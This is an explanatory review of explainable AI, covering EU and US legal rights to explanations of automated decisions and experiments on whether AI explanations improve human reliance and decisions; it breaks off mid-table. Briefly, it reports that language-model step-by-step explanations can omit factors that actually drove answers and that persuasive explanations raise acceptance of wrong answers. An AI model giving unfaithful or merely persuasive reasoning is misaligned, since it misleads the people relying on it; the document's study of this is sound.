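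The information CK received indicated that she had very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts. It appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

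The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Its main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

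The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. It held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, it suggested that the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, it would be easier to use than the formula, but it would not reveal that the bank had recorded the missed payments by mistake. Under the judgment, a separate part of the same right addresses this problem by letting people obtain their personal data and check that they are correct. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data. The judgment also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached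 the result it actually used, if that differed from the one it had given CK.

Trade secrets can still limit what a person receives. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much to pass on. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Companies therefore cannot decide alone what to keep secret, but the person contesting the decision may have to rely on an authority to check information they cannot see.

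### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. The EU's AI Act adds a right for cases where a person makes the decision with help from AI. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the organisation using the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

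The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so someone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR would normally rely on the GDPR instead.

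The right's start date is less clear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and a consumer guide from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave this date for Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) both record a later amendment that postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

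The amendment, as worded on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that Article 86 does not cover it. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed Article 86 too. The applicant's reading fits the text better, but a court may have to decide.

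Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly after it. A bank that keeps using an old scoring system unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation when a decision is fully automated.

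In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. It wants explanations to help people recognise discrimination and breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse to explain.

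The link to complaints makes sense, because a right to complain does little for someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. But an explanation of one decision can hardly prove that the training data were biased. The organisation would have to add information about how it tested the system, and many people would need help interpreting it. BEUC's proposal would probably work best if consumer groups and regulators could examine many explanations together.

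### Refusal notices in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders in the United States that refuse credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants of their right to request them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

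Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. The attributions in the loan example use the same comparison, so the bank would list missed payments (−1.2) first and income (−0.5) second. Another is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If those people earned €32,000 and had missed 0.3 payments on average, the gap would be −1.36 for missed payments and −0.1 for income, so income would look like a much smaller problem than under the first method.

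American lenders need not say in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of employment" without stating that it was too short or how many more years would be enough. American notices thus give reasons for the decision, but an explanation of the kind the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested would be more useful to someone planning another application.

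The American rules do more to help people find errors in one common source of data, the credit report. If a lender relies on one, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The applicant learns where to look without needing to know about European-style access rights. They still have to recognise the error themselves, and a correct report does not show that the lender used it fairly.

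### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Explanations can also make people less likely to contest a decision. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

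| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but their average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. In the study, explanations increased trust by making the process seem fair and, above all, by making people feel that the court respected them.

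An explanation could benefit a person who has lost a case fairly if it dissuades them from a hopeless appeal. Appeals take time and money, and the person may be better off understanding why they lost. People also deserve respect from a court, whether or not that respect changes what they do next.

But the explanation of how the AI worked reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation. People can't judge from general information about a system whether the ruling in their own case was right. They seem to have found it reassuring anyway, perhaps because receiving any explanation felt respectful. A court could therefore also reassure people by politely explaining a bad ruling.

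Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 60% to 50%, whether or not the ruling was correct. The courts would avoid 90 appeals against correct rulings, but ten more people would accept a wrong one. That result seems much worse if the rulings take away people's homes or liberty than if less is at stake.

The participants only imagined a ruling, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain. Discouraging appeals is still a reason for caution, because any organisation that wants fewer complaints has an incentive to choose the most soothing explanation. The danger seems greater than the benefit unless explanations discourage appeals mainly when the decision was right. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a ruling with a mistake they could find, such as a wrong date or a missing document, and seeing whether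 the explanation made them more likely to appeal.

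## Helping people judge when to accept an AI's answer

A polite explanation can make people less likely to appeal against a court ruling, whether or not the ruling was right. Similarly, an explanation may persuade people who use AI themselves to accept a wrong answer. It helps them decide well only if it leads them to accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones.

### Agreement and error recovery

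Two percentages describe how well people make this decision. Agreement is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept. Error recovery is the share of its wrong answers that they replace with the right one. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, people's own accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\times\text{agreement}+(1-p)\times\text{error recovery}$$

Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Someone accepts 72 of the 80 right answers (90% agreement) and corrects six of the 20 wrong ones (30% recovery). They finish with 78 right answers, two fewer than the AI alone, because they rejected eight right answers and corrected only six wrong ones.

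A more accurate AI is harder to outperform. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the person behaved in the same way, the person's accuracy would be 87%.

An explanation can also raise people's accuracy without improving their judgement. For example, it might make them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question, right or wrong. Agreement (how often they accept right answers) would rise from 70% to 80%, and recovery (how often they reject wrong ones) would fall from 40% to 30%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy would rise from 64% to 70%. With one that is right 40% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 52% to 50%. Researchers therefore need to report both agreement and recovery.

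Someone who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. When the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time after seeing its verdict and 52% of the time without seeing it, so most of what looks like overreliance here would have happened anyway.

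Researchers also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found three competing views. A demanding definition it cites requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate AI would not meet this definition, even though few of their answers would be wrong.

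### What earlier experiments found

In many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI was right 87% of the time, so people could have done better by accepting all its answers.

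*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, a result researchers call complementary performance. But they did no better with explanations than when they simply saw the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

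Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence on both sides of a beer review led to less overreliance than highlighting one side, presumably because people noticed reasons to disagree. But in the main study, these adaptive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

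Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by having people give their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this reduced overreliance but required more effort.

Meta-analyses give similar reasons for caution. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments (also cited by Mishra and colleagues) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing to the AI's answer.

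The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, published up to 2025, also had mixed results. Attempts to improve reliance, including explanations, helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts cannot show what distinguished the successful attempts.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its example is an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people have to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws a path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, and they need to solve the maze themselves only if it does.

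This works because checking a path takes much less effort than finding one. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has none. The check also cannot be used when the AI's answer is that the maze has no solution, because there is no path to check.

The effort needed to check an AI's answer matters, as well as whether it can be checked at all. Fok and Weld cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighted paths made answers quicker to check, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone. People may ignore an explanation if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem.

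A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle a factual question, but a feature attribution seldom lets readers check an AI's answer. If an AI highlights the words that led it to call a review fake, the reader learns what influenced the AI but not whether the review is fake.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judge that explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answers and confidence.

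The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test of the idea, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, so borderline cases are open to dispute. They classified the explanations of LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification, but a later experiment with LSAT questions complicates that judgement.

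### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in two very different tasks. In the first, people solved visual puzzles by working out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of shapes and choosing the missing shape from eight options.

In a preliminary study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

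The main puzzle experiment divided 100 people into five groups, and a second experiment divided 80 people into four groups to answer LSAT questions. Everyone answered ten questions. In every group with AI help, the AI was right about six of them.

| Task | Help given with the AI's answer | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
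| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, people who saw language-model explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than for people who saw only the AI's answer. The AI was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations scored 72.5% overall (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725), better than the AI alone. In the puzzle experiment, people with explanations scored just under 60%, and people who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%.

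The current version of the paper reports no significant difference between the explanation and probability groups, although the first version concluded that explanations stopped people from noticing mistakes in the puzzles. Each group had 20 people and therefore only 80 chances to correct a wrong answer. People with explanations corrected 13, and people with probabilities corrected 30.

The two groups also solved different puzzles, so some mistakes may have been easier to correct than others. The explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network for this kind of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues selected the puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

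The advantage was larger in the logic experiment, where people with language-model explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group. The evidence for better recovery is less clear, because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a printing error. Each group also had only 20 people.

People's advantage over the AI might not last with a better model. If their rates of agreement and recovery stayed the same, they would outperform the AI only until its accuracy reached about 81%. Above that, they would lose more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

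### When a probability is useful

Some users of the bird-identification app Merlin wanted to see its confidence so they could decide when to believe it. The puzzle experiment suggests how seeing an AI's confidence might help. DCNet's probabilities were often spread across several options and followed its accuracy fairly closely, so people could give its answer less weight when two options had similar probabilities.

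For the logic questions, Cohen and colleagues got the probabilities by asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option. It often gave its chosen answer a very high probability even when that answer was wrong. Such probabilities do little to help people find mistakes, which may explain why people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the answer.

When an AI's probabilities rise with its accuracy, software can also use them to decide when a person is needed. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the puzzle experiment if the software had accepted DCNet's answer whenever the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than 10 percentage points, and used the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants made every choice. No one tried this arrangement, and people might pay more or less attention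 if they received only the difficult cases.

### Written reasons that increase acceptance

Language models did not improve decisions in every task that involved reading. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and facts about the person. Some also saw an explanation with neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

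The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from accepting wrong predictions. The most persuasive wording did not increase acceptance further. It may have sounded exaggerated, and people took much longer to answer after reading it.

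An explanation in this experiment could point out that a student studied regularly and was rarely absent. The reader could already see these facts, and they were not enough to tell whether the student had passed.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result for judgements of praise. Written reasons from GPT-4 increased overreliance from 66% to 75% among tutors and from 76% to 80% among the other participants. Highlighting parts of the praise had no significant effect on overreliance. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but both took time. Tutors averaged about six seconds per case when they saw only the AI's verdict, and about ten when they also saw its reasons.

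The tutors were less likely than the others to accept the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its right answers and were less accurate overall. Experience therefore did not reliably help people use the AI. Both groups were less accurate than the AI itself, which was right 80% of the time.

### Agreement between parts of the AI

Showing people how an AI reached its overall verdict might help them notice when it has conflicting evidence. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants used photos and specifications to judge whether the asking price was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photos and the other on the specifications. Half of the participants received written reasons.

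| What people saw | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts with reasons | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People's accuracy rose because the AI was right more often than wrong. The two percentages moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, much as they would if people had become more willing to accept any answer the AI gave. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made people less accurate. Even the better group did worse than the AI alone.

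Showing people the AI's separate verdicts mattered mainly when those verdicts agreed. On those cars, it raised people's agreement with right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered error recovery from 37.5% to 25.0%. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its separate verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

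The matching verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistake, but people may have treated them as two independent opinions. The display also included no explanation of what a disagreement meant for the AI's reliability.

The written reasons did slightly better. They raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, mostly because people accepted more correct verdicts. There is no sign that they helped people find mistakes, as error recovery was 40.0% without reasons and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference.

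### Sources and contradictions

Sources can give people evidence from outside the AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions about unusual facts with help from an AI that was right half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy | Calculated accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
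|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw sources without an explanation. Sources also made people agree with the AI more, though less than explanations did. With an AI that was right half the time, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would do better with both, as the last column shows. But an AI that was right 90% of the time would do much better on its own, because these people rejected at least a fifth of the AI's right answers.

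Error recovery was low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the answers right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. People who opened sources may also have been more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The researchers used real sources that were mostly accurate, but links to unsuitable pages, such as one that a student using Copilot found, could make a wrong answer look better supported.

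Some explanations contained enough information to show that the answer was wrong. For example, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI's answer was wrong, people gave the right answer 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time if it did not.

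Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so those three questions may have been easier for another reason. Still, the result suggests that software that highlights contradictions could be useful, because readers could check a marked pair of statements without searching the whole explanation.

### Finding a mistake in the steps

Many language models show their reasoning in steps, and the layout may affect how easily people can check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats with 50 people recruited through university classes. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several passages. GPT-5 generated the solutions, and the researchers put one mistake into some of them. Participants had to say which step, if any, contained a mistake.

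| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Found the step with the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain series of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Steps chosen by a vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
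| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

People most often chose the plan as their favourite, but they were much better at finding mistakes in a plain series of steps. They said mistakes were easiest to find in the series of smaller problems. They did find most of the mistakes in that format, but they also saw more mistakes that were not there than in any other format, which might lead a reader to reject a right answer.

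Each person checked only six solutions in this part of the study, so the percentages come from few cases. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers put mistakes into the factual problems in only two of the six formats. The results justify testing a plain layout, but they don't show that it is best.

People were also looking for mistakes because the task asked them to. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer may read the same steps only to follow the argument, and could miss a mistake that is easy to find during a test.

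### Does being able to check explain the results?

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between their two tasks to how people process words and pictures. To solve a visual puzzle, people have to translate a written explanation into shapes, whereas an explanation of a logic question is already in the same form as the problem. This may be part of the reason, but written explanations also didn't improve accuracy when people judged written praise.

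Checkability fits these results better. Readers can test an argument about an LSAT question against the passage in front of them. But an argument about whether a student passed or a car is too expensive may leave the answer uncertain even if every statement in it is true. For example, readers can check that a car has a scratch without learning what the car is worth.

The LSAT results suggest that whether people can check an answer depends on what the explanation contains as well as on the task. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options and showed people the result unedited. Readers could therefore compare the AI's choice with the alternatives, including the right answer when the AI had chosen a wrong one. The expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study, gave at most two sentences for each correct answer and led to much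 lower accuracy on the same kind of question.

But comparing the options helps only if people can see the right one, or at least evidence that the proposed one is wrong. In the exercise study described earlier, contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, because the named alternative was also wrong whenever the AI made a mistake.

Two results are harder to explain this way. People who had sources but never opened them were still somewhat better at rejecting wrong answers than people without sources (24.2% compared with 19.5%), although differences in the questions or people could explain this. The language-model explanations in the logic experiment may have worked better than the expert ones because they were clearer rather than easier to check. No one measured how easily people could check either kind.

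A direct test would give everyone the same LSAT questions and the same AI answers. One group would see comments only on the AI's choice, and another would see comments of the same total length on all four options. Researchers could also record whether people went back to the passage. If explanations help because people can check them, the second group should correct more mistakes, especially if its members return to the passage.

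Until someone does this, checkability is the most useful way to explain the pattern, but it remains an interpretation of experiments that differed in many other ways. Designers can easily apply it by asking how a reader could use an explanation to discover that the AI's answer is wrong. If the reader couldn't, the explanation is more likely to increase acceptance than to improve judgement.

### Reasons the model may not have used

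A reader can check a model's stated reasoning and still be wrong about how it reached its answer. Lim and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues, which found that step-by-step explanations could leave out factors that had determined a model's answer.

In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, nine of 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's replies described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some believed this because a reply cited sources, and others because it set out the steps of a calculation. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

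Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether explanations improve individual decisions. They are right about mazes. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it does not matter how the AI found it. The same applies to a proof the reader can follow or a quotation that answers a factual question.

When people cannot check an AI's answer directly, they may use its reasoning as evidence that it considered the right things. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a job applicant and says that the applicant has too little experience. The employer can confirm this from the application. But if the AI would have recommended rejecting the applicant anyway because of their age, the explanation is true but omits the reason that should have made the employer doubt the recommendation. Reading the explanation more carefully would not reveal this, but rerunning the application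 with a different age might.

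## Testing whether an explanation helps in the real task

Testing whether an explanation improves an employer's hiring decision requires employers with a decision to make. Rerunning a job application with a different age is not enough. Most published tests leave out the employers, the decision or both.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers still sort these tests into the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

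| Level | Who takes part | Example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Counting the inputs an explanation mentions, on the assumption that fewer is clearer | Earlier tests with people support the measure, the method is at an early stage, or testing on people would be unethical |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople, on a simplified task | Guessing the model's output from an explanation | The question is general, such as which format people can follow under time pressure |
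| Application-grounded | Specialists, on the real task or part of it | Doctors diagnosing patients | The explanation has a particular use |

The simpler levels of evaluation are informative only if their results predict what happens in real use. Counting the inputs in an explanation, for example, is worthwhile if someone has shown that shorter explanations help with that kind of task. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed finding such links between simpler evaluations and real use as an open problem.

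### Guessing the AI's answer

Guessing what a model will output is a common proxy task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared it with making the decision itself, in two experiments. Participants in both saw 24 photos of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

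In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw only the answer, and 18 had no AI.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people trusted more | Photos (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation most people preferred | Photos (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
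| Accuracy with photos | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Accuracy with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

The proxy task did not reveal that people would notice more of the AI's mistakes when shown the photos. Ratings from the real decision would also have misled designers, because people preferred the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but can skip it when judging a meal.

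A third study supports this. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photos, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. Interviewers who ask people to think aloud may therefore overestimate how carefully those people would normally read the explanations.

People who saw explanations were also more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers (74% compared with 68%). But the statistical test appears to have treated 84 people's 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person, so this gain is less certain than it looks. The participants were also online workers who were judging photos, not planning a meal.

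Researchers still use the proxy task of predicting what the AI will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. For some people, though, predicting the AI is the real task. A safety driver in a self-driving car needs to anticipate when the car will brake for no reason.

### Three fraud analysts

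Two experiments at a large online retailer came much closer to real work. The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score. Software approves low-risk orders and blocks high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between, where the model is least certain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past orders and could approve or decline each one. For 200 orders, they saw only the order details. For another 200, they also saw the fraud score. For the remaining 900, they also saw the six inputs that had influenced the score most, according to one of three feature attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter).

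The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With explanations, they were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate than with the score alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The later paper describes it as significant, which contradicts the original results. Jesus and colleagues chose the number of orders in the explanation groups to detect a 15-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

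Half the orders were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. The researchers also counted every mistake equally, whatever the order was worth.

### The same analysts, closer to their real work

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and 3,500 orders they had not seen before. This time 15% were fraudulent, the actual rate among reviewed orders. Analysts could also refer an order to a senior colleague, as they could at work. In two additional groups of orders, the "explanation" showed either randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

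The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The researchers estimated, with the analysts' advice, that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300 and blocking a genuine one costs $80. A genuine order that goes through is worth $400, because the customer is likely to buy again.

Suppose there are 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Approving them all would be 85% accurate but lose $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13%. An analyst who caught eight frauds and blocked ten genuine orders would be 83% accurate but lose 8.5%. Approving everything would therefore score higher on accuracy but lose the retailer more money.

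| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
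| Same, with random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Same, with irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In 2022 the score made the analysts more accurate and cut their average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals, each of which was counted as ten minutes. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Real explanations did no better than random or irrelevant ones.

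The analysts' ratings did not match their performance. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest loss (not a significant difference). They noticed when explanations were random or irrelevant and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were about as good.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the new conclusion to the more realistic design. That is plausible, but they changed the fraud rate, the analysts' options and the number of orders at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The analysts were also more experienced by then. In both experiments they saw the order details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could have affected the comparisons.

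The experiments also had only three participants, although these were all the fraud analysts available. The analysts received no feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations better. The experiments are good evidence that feature attributions did not help this team with uncertain orders, but not that explanations fail in general.

In interviews, the analysts said they wanted explanations they could check against the order and their team's usual practice. They also suggested showing how accurate explanations had been for earlier orders.

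### Explanations that contain no information

The random and irrelevant inputs served as placebo explanations, which look like real explanations but give the reader no useful information. Researchers can use them to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier experiments that found placebo explanations could raise trust. In one of them, this happened only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

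*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebo explanations with online workers learning chess. An AI recommended moves in up to ten practice puzzles, then participants tried up to five puzzles without help. One group received no explanations, another received placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

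In the test without help, people who had received useful explanations scored significantly higher than the placebo group (0.129 compared with 0.102, on a measure combining speed and number of moves). The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the AI explained its moves, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown this difference.

According to the paper's abstract, most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, but in this experiment people given placebo explanations were no more satisfied than people given none. The screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. Those given useful explanations were not significantly more satisfied than people given none either. After the researchers excluded unfinished and careless attempts, each group had only 20 to 25 people.

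### How often researchers test with people

Two counts suggest that few papers on explainable AI include tests with people, but they measured different things.

| | Review for the financial sector | Count of published papers |
|---|---|---|
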